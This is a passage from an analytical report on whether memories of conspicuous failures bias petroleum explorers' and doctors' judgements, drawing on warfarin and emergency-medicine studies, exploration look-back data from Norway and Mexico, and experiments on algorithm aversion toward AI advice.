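Medical records provide better evidence because they show what professionals did in real cases before and after a memorable one. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) covers doctors in Ontario. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat, and warfarin prevents strokes in people who have it but can cause serious bleeding. The researchers identified doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking warfarin, then compared each doctor's last other patient before the bleed with the first one after it.

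The 530 doctors prescribed warfarin to 48.5% of these patients in the 90 days before the bleed and to 41.9% in the 90 days after. After adjustment for the patients' medical risks, the odds of a prescription fell by 21%, a result of borderline statistical significance. The odds were 40% lower than before the bleed for patients seen three to six months after it, and still 28% lower for those seen nine to twelve months after. Prescriptions for an unrelated heart drug didn't change. More than 90% of the patients were at high risk of stroke under medical guidelines, so prescribing less warfarin probably did harm.

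Choudhry and colleagues repeated the analysis for 704 doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin. Remembering the stroke should have made these doctors prescribe the drug more often, but their prescribing did not change significantly in any period. For the first 90 days, this is weak evidence that doctors respond differently to strokes and bleeds. The 21% fall in the odds of prescribing after a bleed is equivalent to a rise of about 27%, and the study could reliably detect only rises of about 30% or more. The evidence is stronger at three to six months, when a response as strong as the 40% fall after a bleed would have been a 67% rise, but the upper limit of the confidence interval was a 34% rise.

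Hospital records can't prove that the bleeds caused the change. The doctors whose patients bled were also already prescribing warfarin more often than the others before the bleeds, so they may not be typical.

Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, studied the effect of making a diagnosis rather than of seeing a bad result. He compared how often emergency doctors tested for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, before and after diagnosing one in another patient. The records covered 7,370 doctors at 104 American veterans' hospitals and 416,720 visits by patients with shortness of breath, which is one sign of a clot.

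Doctors tested 9.0% of the patients on average. In the ten days after diagnosing a clot, their testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), or about 15% of the average rate. The rate showed no such increase after they diagnosed a collapsed lung, and they didn't order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing a clot. A general increase in caution is therefore an unlikely explanation.

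Morgenstern (2022), in *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine*, argues that the increase in testing must be bias because it disappeared after ten days, whereas learning would have lasted. Ly is more careful. He found no significant increase after the tenth day, but his margins of error were so wide that an increase as large as the initial one was still possible. He also couldn't tell whether the doctors had started to test too much or had previously tested too little. When a reader raised a similar objection, Morgenstern agreed that the study doesn't show which rate of testing is better, though he thinks doctors generally test too much for clots.

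The medical studies are informative because one patient's bleed or clot is almost no evidence about the next patient, yet trained professionals seem to have changed real decisions after seeing one. In drilling, neighbouring prospects can share a cause of failure, so some caution after a dry hole is justified, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The medical results therefore make it plausible that explorers overreact, but they can't show by how much.

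The pace of decisions also differs, since emergency doctors see patients every day, while a committee may judge only a few prospects a year, after months of study. A ten-day effect could be gone before the next meeting, and Ly warns that his results don't extend to doctors who see patients infrequently. The warfarin effect, however, lasted long enough to matter on a drilling schedule. Ly's result may be more relevant to how reviewers act, because ordering a test resembles asking for another survey, which can stop a well without anyone formally rejecting it.

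### Why a mistaken rejection goes uncorrected

An exaggerated fear of one type of prospect persists because it leads reviewers to reject similar prospects, so they never see the results that would eventually correct it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Excessive optimism does get corrected, because a reviewer who overrates a type of prospect approves more of them, sees too many dry holes and becomes less optimistic.

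Suppose 1,000 reviewers each cover a different area, and in every area one prospect in five is a discovery. Each reviewer approves five wells, then judges the area by the share that succeeded. About 328 reviewers see five dry holes (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328) and approve no more. The other 672 approve twenty more wells each.

| | Average success rate seen after 5 wells | Average success rate seen at the end |
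|---|---|---|
| 328 reviewers with no discovery | 0% | 0%, with no further wells |
| 672 reviewers with at least one | 30% | 22%, after 25 wells |
| All 1,000 reviewers | 20% | 15% |

The lucky reviewers started out too optimistic, and the extra wells brought their estimates close to the truth. The unlucky reviewers' estimates stayed at zero. As a group, the reviewers now underestimate their areas, even though each remembers every well correctly. If reviewers also give vivid failures too much weight, more of them will stop early and the group will underestimate its areas even further.

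Better statistics reduce the problem but don't remove it. A reviewer who used Laplace's formula from the previous section would stop only if the first seven holes were all dry, but this would happen to about 21% of such reviewers. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect also appears when people take fewer samples after a bad start rather than stopping. In his example, a learner sees two results, then ten more if the average of those two is above the true value but only one more if it is below. About 59% of such learners end up with an average that is too low, compared with 50% if everyone took the same number of samples.

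Denrell also considers ideal learners, who start from sound prior beliefs and weigh each result correctly. Their beliefs are unbiased on average, but under standard assumptions most of them still underestimate the true average, while a minority overestimate it by a wide margin. Experienced reviewers could therefore be pessimistic because of which wells they had a chance to see, even if their memories are unbiased.

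Relying on the break-even chance can add to the distortion because it values each well separately. In the earlier example of an untested play, two dry holes lowered the next prospect's PoS to about 11%, just under the 12% threshold. Taken alone, a third well would lose about $7 million on average. But a discovery there would prove the play, giving a fourth prospect a 40% chance of success and an average value of $140 million. An 11% chance of that gain adds about $15 million to the third well's value, which makes it worth drilling. An AI that plans a sequence of wells could recommend it for this reason, while a reviewer who remembers the two dry holes and considers only the third well's chance of success would reject it.

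Sometimes the outcome of a rejected prospect becomes known because another company takes over the licence and drills. The company that rejected it can also make a deliberate effort to recover the results. Otherwise neither the reviewer nor the AI learns anything from rejected prospects. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a harsher version, in which each acceptance makes later decisions better informed but a rejection erases the accumulated information. This might describe a company that leaves a basin and disbands the team that knew it.

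Denrell and March conclude that the bias against risky and new options shrinks when people learn more slowly or remember less reliably. A forgetful company would return to some areas it had abandoned too soon, but also to areas it had been right to leave, which Denrell and March regard as the drawback of reducing the bias.

### Fear of blame can look like a biased memory

A manager may reject a good prospect without any error of memory or judgement. Suppose the probability of success is 20% and the company's break-even chance is 12%, so the company should drill. If a dry hole would damage the manager's career as much as a discovery would help it, the manager's personal break-even chance is 50%. The prospect falls short of that, so the manager turns it down.

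The warfarin results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the availability heuristic. A stroke is also dramatic and easy to remember, so availability alone would predict more prescribing after a stroke, just as it predicts less after a bleed. Choudhry and colleagues also discuss the "chagrin factor", the idea that doctors avoid the choice they would most regret. A doctor may feel responsible for a bleed caused by a drug they prescribed, but blame the disease for a stroke in an untreated patient. Patients can't sue the veterans' hospital doctors in Ly's study in civil court, which removes one source of blame, but those doctors can still be embarrassed about having missed a clot.

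This imbalance is probably worse in exploration, because hardly anyone can tell who turned down a discovery, while the untreated patient's stroke at least appears in the hospital's records.

The industry recognises the problem. In his talk *Bias and Uncertainty*, Marc Bond (2024) separates mental errors from motivational bias, in which people shape their judgements to suit an outcome they want, often out of self-interest. He notes that motivational bias can produce conservatism as well as optimism, and that people tend to judge a decision by its result instead of by how it was made. When 124 people who had taken his firm's course on bias reported which biases they had encountered, motivational bias came second, at 48%, behind anchoring, the habit of sticking too closely to a starting figure, at 77%. Availability bias wasn't among the top four, but this is only weak evidence against its influence,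 because people can't easily notice a bias that works without their awareness.

Showing a manager the full record of comparable wells might correct a distorted memory, but it won't help someone who already believes the record and fears the consequences of another dry hole. A company could try to tell these cases apart by asking managers for the PoS separately from the decision. If a manager estimates the PoS accurately and still turns down good prospects, fear of blame is a likely reason. Low estimates are harder to interpret, because a manager who has already decided to say no may lower the PoS to justify it. It would help to compare the manager's estimates with those of equally experienced people who wouldn't be held responsible for the well.

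### When a strong reaction is justified

Defenders of experienced reviewers can reply that people should react strongly to a rare disaster, and they are right when the disaster reveals that an earlier estimate was badly wrong. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its well design is sound, in which case each well has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil or gas). The other 1% is the chance that a design flaw raises the risk to 1 in 100. Overall, the company puts the risk at about 0.02% per well. If a blowout then happens, the chance that the design is flawed rises to about 50%, and the risk for the next well rises to about 0.5%, about 25 times the earlier estimate.

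The argument about rare disasters applies only to surprising failures, and a dry hole usually isn't one, because dry holes are costly but common. But if a team had given a prospect a 90% chance of success because of a particular seismic signal, a dry hole there would be a good reason to doubt every other prospect that relies on the same signal, including those an AI has ranked highly because of it.

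A failure can also change what the company can afford. The break-even formula assumes that a company can survive a run of losses, so a small explorer with money for only one more well may reasonably demand better odds after a dry hole than before it. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but the PoS should still reflect the geology. If the reviewer lowers the PoS instead, the record will wrongly indicate doubt about the geology, and the AI's developers may try to correct a mistake that the model didn't make.

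The size of the loss can therefore help a company tell which kind of reaction it is seeing. A $200 million dry hole and a $20 million one provide the same geological evidence if they tested the same play equally well. A reviewer who lowers the next prospect's probability of success more after the expensive well, or after a well they personally backed, is responding to something other than the geological evidence.

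## What drilling records show about explorers' forecasts

If memories of dry holes dominate explorers' judgement, their pre-drill estimates of the chance of success should be too low on average, and lowest after a conspicuous failure. The estimates should be too high if explorers forget failures too easily. The best evidence on the averages comes from look-back studies, which compare many forecasts with what the wells found.

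### More discoveries than forecast

Mexico's oil regulator discusses companies' drilling plans in recorded public sessions and later posts the drilling results. *Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes in Mexico in 2018–2022* (Milkov, 2022, Natural Resources Research) compares forecasts with results for 80 wells from 2019 to 2021. The companies had given these wells an average probability of success of 35%, which implies 28 discoveries. They made 46, a success rate of 58%. Milkov calculates that if the forecasts had been sound, the chance of 46 or more discoveries would have been about 0.0015%. The true chance is probably higher, because wells in the same play tend to succeed or fail together, but 18 extra discoveries are too many to attribute to luck.

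The forecasts were too low at every level. Among the 52 wells with a stated chance of 21% to 40%, 52% succeeded. Pemex, the state company, gave its wells an average 36% chance of success, and 61% succeeded. International companies gave theirs 33%, and 45% succeeded. Local companies also averaged 33%, and 8 of their 12 wells were discoveries. The forecasts were similar but the results varied widely, so explorers may have been quoting a customary figure of about a third, although samples this small could also differ by chance.

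Milkov found the same error in earlier records from Norway and the Netherlands, and had already found it in 25 wells that Lundin Petroleum drilled off Norway (Milkov, 2017, *Integrate instead of ignoring*).

| Wells | Average PoS | Success rate | Discoveries forecast | Discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1990–2002 (300 wells) | 29% | 45% | 87 | 134 |
| Netherlands, 2005–2018 (126 wells) | 53% | 64% | about 67 | about 81 |
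| Lundin, Norway, 2011–2015 (25 wells) | 26% | 52% | 6 or 7 | 13 |
| Mexico, 2019–2021 (80 wells) | 35% | 58% | 28 | 46 |

A well-calibrated AI would have given the first group of Norwegian wells a 45% chance of success on average. Reviewers used to figures around 29% would probably have thought it far too optimistic and lowered its estimates.

ExxonMobil is an exception. Rudolph and Goulding compared the company's forecasts with its results from 1994 to 2015 in *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results*, and judged the forecasts objective overall. *Managing Uncertainties for Exploration Success*, a 2019 conference abstract, reports a geological success rate of around 50% over about 550 ExxonMobil wells, with forecasts only slightly too low on average. The company's explorers therefore had more than 250 failures to remember and still came close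 to the right figure, so dry holes evidently don't have to lower estimates much. But ExxonMobil was assessing its own forecasts, and Milkov notes that companies' recent reports on themselves tend to be flattering, while independent studies keep finding errors.

Even ExxonMobil underestimated the chances of one group of prospects, those with direct seismic signs of hydrocarbons. These signs are survey features that the oil or gas itself can produce, such as an unusually strong echo from a gas-filled layer. Prospects with such signs succeeded about twice as often as those without. The explorers may have been wary because they remembered misleading signals, or they may have started from a geological estimate and adjusted it too little. Either habit could cause problems when people review AI recommendations, many of which rely on seismic measurements.

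### Discoveries smaller than forecast

Explorers' forecasts of size err in the other direction. *Exploration look-back analyses*, from Norway's regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, compares the amounts companies expected to find with the size of their discoveries. Estimates in applications for the eighth to fourteenth licensing rounds were too high by an average factor of 2.2. Companies competing for a licence may have strategic reasons to exaggerate, so the regulator also examined the estimates that companies made for drilling. These were too high by a factor of 2.5 in both 1990–1997 and 1998–2007, although by the later period most prospects were based on three-dimensional seismic surveys.

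For 2007–2016, the factor was 1.4 for oil and 2.1 for gas. The lower figure for oil may partly reflect a change of method, because the newer analysis counts drilling targets and the older ones counted wells. Companies' ranges were also too narrow and too high. About 80% of discoveries should fall between the P90 and P10 values, with 10% below. Only 58% of oil discoveries and 47% of gas discoveries fell inside the range, while 36% of oil discoveries and 37% of gas discoveries fell below it.

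These are the latest comparisons of Norwegian forecasts with results in the regulator's own publications on exploration. *Exploration*, a chapter of the 2026 resource report by the regulator, now called Sodir, gives success rates but does not compare them with forecasts. Companies made about 370 discoveries in around 730 exploration wells between 2000 and 2025, a rate of about 50%. In 2025 they made 21 discoveries in 40 wells, close to the long-run rate.

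Explorers well beyond Norway also overestimate the size of discoveries. *Recommended practices in exploration assurance*, by Bond, Citron and Weaver, draws on fourteen studies of companies exploring basins around the world. Far more than a fifth of the discoveries were smaller than the size the company had given an 80% chance of exceeding. In Britain, only 4 of 26 recent discoveries were larger than estimated, according to GEO ExPro's *Death by 0.9*.

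The results from Mexico are less consistent. International companies there expected an average of 324 million barrels of oil equivalent (a unit that puts oil and gas on one scale) in the six prospects that became measured discoveries, and found 132 million. Pemex expected an average of 54 million in its 25 discoveries and found 82 million. Pemex therefore underestimated both its chance of success and the size of its discoveries, while the international companies showed the more familiar pattern of underestimating the chance and overestimating the size. Individual results ranged from one discovery 12 times larger than forecast to another 190 times smaller.

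### Can one bias explain both errors?

Companies in Norway underestimated their chances of finding oil but overestimated how much they would find. General pessimism can't explain this, because it would have lowered both estimates. It could describe Pemex's forecasts, though.

The availability heuristic could produce both errors if explorers remember dry holes when they judge the chance of a discovery and famous giant fields when they judge its size. Rose (2014), a specialist in exploration risk, doesn't include availability among the five most prevalent biases in exploration, but he mentions "misleading spectacular examples" under representativeness, the habit of judging by resemblance. The observed pattern lends this explanation little support, because explorers can recall vivid discoveries as well as vivid failures, and availability could therefore explain chances that were too high just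 as easily.

A simpler possibility is that the forecasts and the results use different definitions of success. Some companies estimate the chance of finding any oil or gas that will flow, while others estimate the chance of finding at least a minimum amount, commonly between 1 and 10 million barrels. If a later review counts every discovery as a success, forecasts based on a minimum amount will seem too low.

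Suppose a company has 100 similar prospects and correctly gives each a 20% chance of holding more than 20 million barrels, with an average of 100 million if it does. Each prospect also has a 15% chance of holding a smaller amount, averaging 5 million barrels. Drilling them all yields 20 large discoveries and 15 small ones, totaling 2,075 million barrels. Someone who compared the forecasts with all 35 discoveries would conclude that the company had put the chance at 20% when it was 35%, and the average size at 100 million barrels when it was 59 million. Both apparent errors would come from counting the small discoveries, when the forecasts covered only those above 20 million barrels.

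Norway's figures give this explanation some support. Sodir's *Exploration activity and results over the past decade* puts the success rate since 1967 at about 46% counting all discoveries and about 29% counting only commercial ones. The second figure matches the 29% average probability of success in the Norwegian forecasts of 1990–2002. The periods differ, so this may be a coincidence, but explorers may often have used "success" to mean a discovery worth developing.

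If differing definitions were the only explanation, companies should find about as much oil and gas in total as they predicted after allowing for the chance of failure. The company in the example expected 20 × 100, or 2,000 million barrels, and found almost exactly that, because small discoveries add very little. But the Norwegian wells of 1990–2002 delivered only 55% of the predicted total and the Dutch wells 70%, so companies in those two countries must have overestimated the size of their prospects as well.

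Companies found 89% of the volume they expected from the Mexican wells, but mostly by luck. After the first 53 of the 71 wells with reported volumes, they had found only about half of what they expected. Four large Pemex discoveries then made up most of the shortfall.

Self-interest could also produce both errors. A team has some protection against a dry well if it stated a low chance of success, and is more likely to get the well approved if it promises a large discovery. If the well is dry, nobody learns how much a discovery would have held, so the exaggerated size goes unnoticed. According to GEO ExPro, competition for money gives exploration teams in international companies a reason to be upbeat about volumes. Milkov considers such pressure a likely cause of poor forecasts, but calls the evidence for it anecdotal.

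The two errors can cancel out in the financial case for a well. The dome from the first section has a 20% chance of a $440 million discovery and a dry-hole cost of $60 million, so its expected value is $40 million. If the team states the chance as 13% and the discovery's value as $710 million, the expected value is still $40 million. Correcting only one of those numbers then makes the case less accurate. If a reviewer adopts a sound 20% from an AI but keeps the team's inflated value, the expected value rises to $94 million. If the reviewer corrects the value but keeps the team's 13%, the expected value falls to $5 million and a good prospect looks barely worth drilling.

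### Why the stated chance comes out low

Many explorers say forecasts come out too low because explorers multiply too many cautious numbers together. According to Rene Jonk, a former ExxonMobil geologist quoted in GEO ExPro, people at the company called this "Death by 0.9". Explorers are reluctant to give any geological condition a chance of 1, even when the evidence is overwhelming, so they write 0.9. Stuart Archer of Harbour Energy cites the Kimmeridge Clay, the rock that supplied most of the oil in the central and northern North Sea. Where nearby fields already produce oil from it, he sees no reason to treat its presence as uncertain.

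Small discounts accumulate, as with the dome in the first section. Suppose a company calculates the PoS by multiplying nine factors, one with a true probability of 0.5 and the other eight practically certain. If the team gives each of those eight a 0.9, the PoS falls from 50% to about 22%. With only four factors, taking a tenth off each would turn 45% into about 30%, which is roughly the size of the Norwegian companies' error in 1990–2002. Small discounts would therefore be enough to cause that error, but the match doesn't show that they did, since nobody has recorded which factors the companies wrongly marked down.

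A 0.9 might come from memory. A geologist who once saw a "certain" reservoir turn out to be missing could refuse ever to write 1 again. But the number can also come from a rule of thumb or fear of blame. Jan de Jager, formerly an explorer at Shell, thinks a figure of 99% would be a "covering-your-back exercise", though a harmless one, because even nine such factors lower the PoS by less than a tenth. He sees no reason to go below 100% if no well in the area has failed for the reason in question. Under that rule, remembering every past well would often raise the estimate. In a poll that followed the discussion, 71 of 103 respondents agreed that explorers could sometimes use 1.

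In his study of Lundin, Milkov emphasises base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore the record of comparable wells in favour of details about the case at hand. He thinks explorers do this because they don't see the record as relevant to their own prospect. Similarly, in Peel and Brooks's experience, many geoscientists simply use the past success rate as the future chance "if they consider the past success versus failure statistics at all".

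Neglecting the base rate can make an estimate too high or too low. Someone who ignored Norway's record of about 50% could just as well state 70% as 30%. Neglect explains why nobody corrects a low figure, but something else must make it low, such as the accumulated discounts or the memory of dry holes. Milkov's diagnosis is therefore compatible with the claim that vivid memories of dry holes lower estimates, but it isn't evidence for that claim.

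In research by Quirk and colleagues, cited by Milkov, about 75% of practitioners believed that exploration teams usually got the probability of success right or set it too high, rather than too low. In *Can oil and gas exploration deliver on prediction?*, Herrington, Archer and colleagues (2018) likewise consider geological risk assessments in proven plays usually sound, and attribute disappointing results to overestimated volumes.

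This gap between opinion and record may be the best hint in the look-back evidence that failures dominate memory, but it could also arise because explorers remember wells that found oil but made no money as failures. According to figures from the research firm Westwood published in Offshore (2022), 49% of the 298 exploration wells drilled off Norway between 2012 and 2021 found oil or gas, but only 24% were commercial successes. An explorer who counts only commercial successes would remember about three failures in every four wells, while one who counts every discovery would remember about two. If the first explorer then estimated the chance of any discovery at 25%, the estimate would be too low even though the memory was accurate, because it would be based on the rate of commercial success.

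### How the choice of wells affects the comparison

Look-back studies cover only prospects that a company chose to drill, which should make the stated chances of success look too high. Suppose 100 prospects each have a true chance of 30%, but the team estimates half of them at 20% and half at 40%. The estimates average 30%, so they are unbiased overall. The company drills the 50 prospects with the higher estimates, and 15 of them succeed. A look-back study would then find a stated chance of 40% but a success rate of 30%, because the company drilled the prospects whose chances the team had overestimated.

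The records show the reverse, so whatever lowers the stated chance must be strong enough to overcome this effect. In Mexico the effect was probably small, because companies hardly chose prospects by PoS. The average PoS was 33% for all 375 prospects they presented and 34% for those they drilled.

Companies did select for size. The median offshore prospect was expected to hold 51 million barrels of oil equivalent, compared with 81 million for the median drilled prospect. The same arithmetic therefore applies to volumes. If every prospect holds 100 million barrels, but unbiased errors put half the estimates at 50 million and half at 150 million, a company that drills only the prospects with the higher estimates will find two-thirds of what it expected. Selection could therefore explain part of the optimism about size even if the forecasters were unbiased, but it does not explain the low chances.

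Where a company drills on a prospect also affects its success rate. In a comment printed in GEO ExPro, Bill Wilks of Merlin Energy Resources points out that companies rarely drill the highest point of a structure. Oil and gas rise, so a well on the flank can miss a small accumulation at the top. The well therefore has a lower chance of success than the prospect, and the success rate should be lower than the stated PoS. Milkov concludes that the underestimation of PoS in Mexico was probably even worse than his figures show.

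One form of selection would work in the reviewers' favour. If the people who chose the wells knew things that the stated PoS left out, the drilled prospects could do better than forecast even though the forecasts were right for the whole collection. In Mexico, 375 prospects at an average of 33% should contain about 124 discoveries. The 80 wells with known results account for 46, so the other 295 prospects would have to contain 78, a success rate of 26%. Nobody can rule this out until those prospects are drilled, but it would require a remarkable ability to tell good prospects from bad ones, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts that separated them only weakly.

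Look-back studies also can't detect the hot stove effect described earlier, because companies don't drill the prospects they reject, which leaves no results to compare with the forecasts. Suppose companies understate all chances in the same proportion as in Mexico, where they put a 58% chance at 35%. They would then put a true chance of 20% at 12%, the dome's break-even chance. Prospects with true chances between 12% and 20% would be worth drilling, but their estimated chances would fall below break-even.

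### Resolution, experience and familiarity

Explorers in Mexico were better at ranking prospects than at stating their chances. Wells that became discoveries had an average PoS of 38%, compared with 30% for dry wells. The ranking had some value even with this small gap. Of the 34 wells with a PoS above 35%, 74% succeeded, compared with 46% of the other 46 wells. These explorers separated successes from failures much less well than Ben did in the first section, but like him, they could have improved their forecasts by raising them all.

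The Norwegian wells of 1990–2002 showed similar resolution. The discoveries had an average PoS of 33%, and the overall average of 29% implies about 26% for the dry holes. Lundin's forecasts showed no resolution, averaging 25% for the 13 discoveries and 27% for the 12 dry holes. Rudolph and Goulding report that ExxonMobil's forecasts did separate high-risk prospects from low-risk ones.

Company averages reveal little about how well individual explorers forecast. For *Forecasting abilities of individual petroleum explorers* (2020), Milkov asked 104 explorers about eleven wells, some of which were then drilled in late 2018 and 2019. Most participants had more than 16 years of experience. Their estimates for the same well varied widely, and the average estimate distinguished poorly between discoveries and dry holes. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about outcomes, they did only slightly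 better than guessing. More experienced explorers did only slightly better than less experienced ones, and academic degrees made little apparent difference.

More surprisingly, people who had worked up the prospect themselves, or had studied a company's private data on it, forecast worse on average than people who saw only the limited public information in the survey. Attachment to their own prospects could explain this, but so could chance, because all 104 participants judged the same few wells. If the insiders were wrong about two of them, more answers from other people wouldn't make the result more reliable. Milkov calls the findings preliminary.

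The survey is evidence against the strong claim that long careers give reviewers a clear advantage. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that reviewers can recognise a specific fault they have seen before, because it tested overall forecasts. It also didn't separate explorers who had been through costly failures from those who had only worked for a long time.

Bond and colleagues write, from 40 years of work with companies, that an assurance team is less likely to be too conservative the better it knows a prospect. They give no measurements to support this. If they are right, some of the caution that seems to come from a past failure may instead come from not knowing the prospect well. Even committee members with no bad memories would then be more cautious about an AI recommendation that reached them late and with little explanation.

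Memories of failure may also be accurate for one place but misleading in another. In the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's analysis of wells from 2007–2016, companies blamed the source rock or migration for 46% of the dry targets in the North Sea, and failed traps for 28%. Failed traps were the most common reason in both the Norwegian Sea (38%) and the Barents Sea. Missing reservoir rock accounted for 27% of dry targets in the Barents Sea, compared with 16% in the North Sea. When geologists move from one sea to another, their expectations about what goes wrong no longer fit. These figures are uncertain because companies report the causes six months after a well and several causes often combine.

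A play's age has a similar effect. Rudolph and Goulding found that ExxonMobil's success rate was lower in new plays, rose as a play matured and fell again in very mature ones. An explorer relying on memory would therefore be too pessimistic about a play's middle years after seeing its early dry holes, or too optimistic about its last years after joining in the middle.

### Comparing forecasts before and after a dry hole

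The look-back results above are averages across companies, countries and types of prospect. They confirm the first prediction of the case against vivid memories, that stated chances of success should be too low, but the rival explanations predict this too. Only the second prediction, that stated chances should fall further after a conspicuous failure, would distinguish the effect of memory from the rival explanations. Testing it requires comparing the same reviewers' estimates before and after such a failure.

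Each reviewer would estimate the PoS of a set of undrilled prospects before and after the failed well. The prospects should lie in plays with no geological connection to that well, so that its result gives no reason to change the estimates. Colleagues not involved in the well would judge the same prospects, to reveal changes that affected everyone. If those involved lowered their estimates and their colleagues didn't, the experience of failure would be the likely cause, although fear of blame would be hard to separate from memory. The researchers could also check whether an expensive dry hole had more effect than a cheap one, and whether a spectacular discovery raised the estimates.

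A change in reviewers' estimates is much easier to measure than a change in their accuracy, because it requires no drilling. If PoS estimates typically differ by about 15 points from one prospect to the next, roughly 140 estimates before the dry hole and 140 after it would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5 points. Having reviewers judge the same prospects twice would reduce that number considerably. Only drilling can show whether the new estimates are better or worse, though if estimates were already too low, a further fall would usually make calibration worse.

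Public records could support a rougher version. First Break's *Norway releases historic data from wildcat wells* reports the release of forecasts and results for Norwegian exploration wells from 1990 to 2000. A researcher could use these to check whether a company's stated chances of success fell after its most conspicuous dry holes, but only for prospects that it went on to drill.

The Mexican recordings avoid that limitation because they include hundreds of undrilled prospects. They also cover a period with several large disappointments, including dry holes at Yaxchilan Este (operated by Petronas) and Alom (operated by Cairn). Companies presented some prospects more than once, and Milkov used only the latest forecasts. Comparing them with the earlier ones would show whether a company had lowered its estimate for a prospect after a dry hole elsewhere. But these are company forecasts, so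 a change could reflect new survey data or new staff, and it wouldn't show what any individual reviewer remembered.

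## How people treat AI advice after it has been wrong

Researchers can't use drilling records to isolate how a remembered failure affects a reviewer. Experiments come closer because researchers can choose who sees an adviser fail. None of the experiments below involved drilling, and most used students or online volunteers. They show fairly consistently that people rely less on AI after seeing it make mistakes. This sometimes costs them money, because the AI was still better than the alternative, but it sometimes protects them from bad advice.

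### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it performs better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the effect in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested it in five experiments.

In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read the test scores, work experience and other details of real students and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the results, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast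 within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although it was the better bet in all five experiments. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the business school task, and 90% to 97% more in a task that involved ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Even in the airline task, seeing the model's forecasts made people less likely to bet on it. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform the human. This group still chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen its forecasts, though in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

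In the first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how often they expected each set of forecasts to fall within five percentiles of the truth, and the answers help explain the result.

| What people had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts only | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts only | 28% | 33% |
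| Both sets | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate, worked out from average bonuses | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen only the model's forecasts judged its accuracy better than people who had seen nothing, so their loss of confidence in it was justified. But they still overestimated their own accuracy, and so wrongly came to see themselves as better forecasters than the model. A reviewer could make the same mistake after a dry hole by correctly losing some confidence in an AI they had overrated, then relying on their own judgement without losing any confidence in that.

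People who saw both sets of forecasts rated the model slightly higher than the human, but across the experiments most people who had seen the model's forecasts bet on the human.

In the fifth experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model err were again less likely to choose it. People in this experiment were more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than people in the first experiment were to choose it over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues tentatively suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm could replace. They also cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who knew the subject well relied less on a statistical rule and performed worse as a result. Both points are discouraging for exploration, where the reviewers are experts and the AI does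 work that they or their colleagues used to do.

Participants in these experiments had to make an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a reviewer can accept a recommendation and adjust it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Outright rejection may therefore be less common in exploration than the early experiments imply. But small adjustments can have the same effect as rejection. For the dome in the first section, taking an eighth off each factor pushed the prospect below its break-even chance.

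### How far reliance falls

People don't start out hostile to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. In the first row of the table, people with no experience of the model likewise expected it to do better than they would.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much people would bid to use an AI tool after seeing it fail. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought that chance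 was worth.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Mistakes clearly reduced reliance, but by surprisingly little. Each success earned $0.50, so if the ten examples were a fair guide, the tool was worth $0.45 an attempt after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. People bid less than this in every group, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of the tool fell by 20.

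Participants had some reason to hesitate to use the tool. They had to write the instructions themselves in the paid rounds, and they may already have had opinions of AI that ten examples changed only partly. Still, they didn't abandon the tool after one mistake. Those who had seen it fail only once undervalued it most, so general wariness of AI hurt them more than any overreaction to errors.

Anthis and colleagues also expected people to be harsher about errors on easy diagrams, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. In exploration, the equivalent would be an AI missing a fault any geologist could see. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more, so a small effect remains possible. People who rarely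 read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

This experiment confirms that errors reduce reliance on AI. It did not test whether people forgive other people more easily than they forgive AI, because no group watched a person make the same mistakes.

### Drivers who know the place

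The closest field parallel to a geologist who remembers a failed well is a study of ride-hailing drivers. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Algorithm Aversion*, studied drivers on a large Asian platform whose AI recommended where to go next. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own past experience of that place at that time, or when other drivers were doing something else. They copied one another most under uncertainty.

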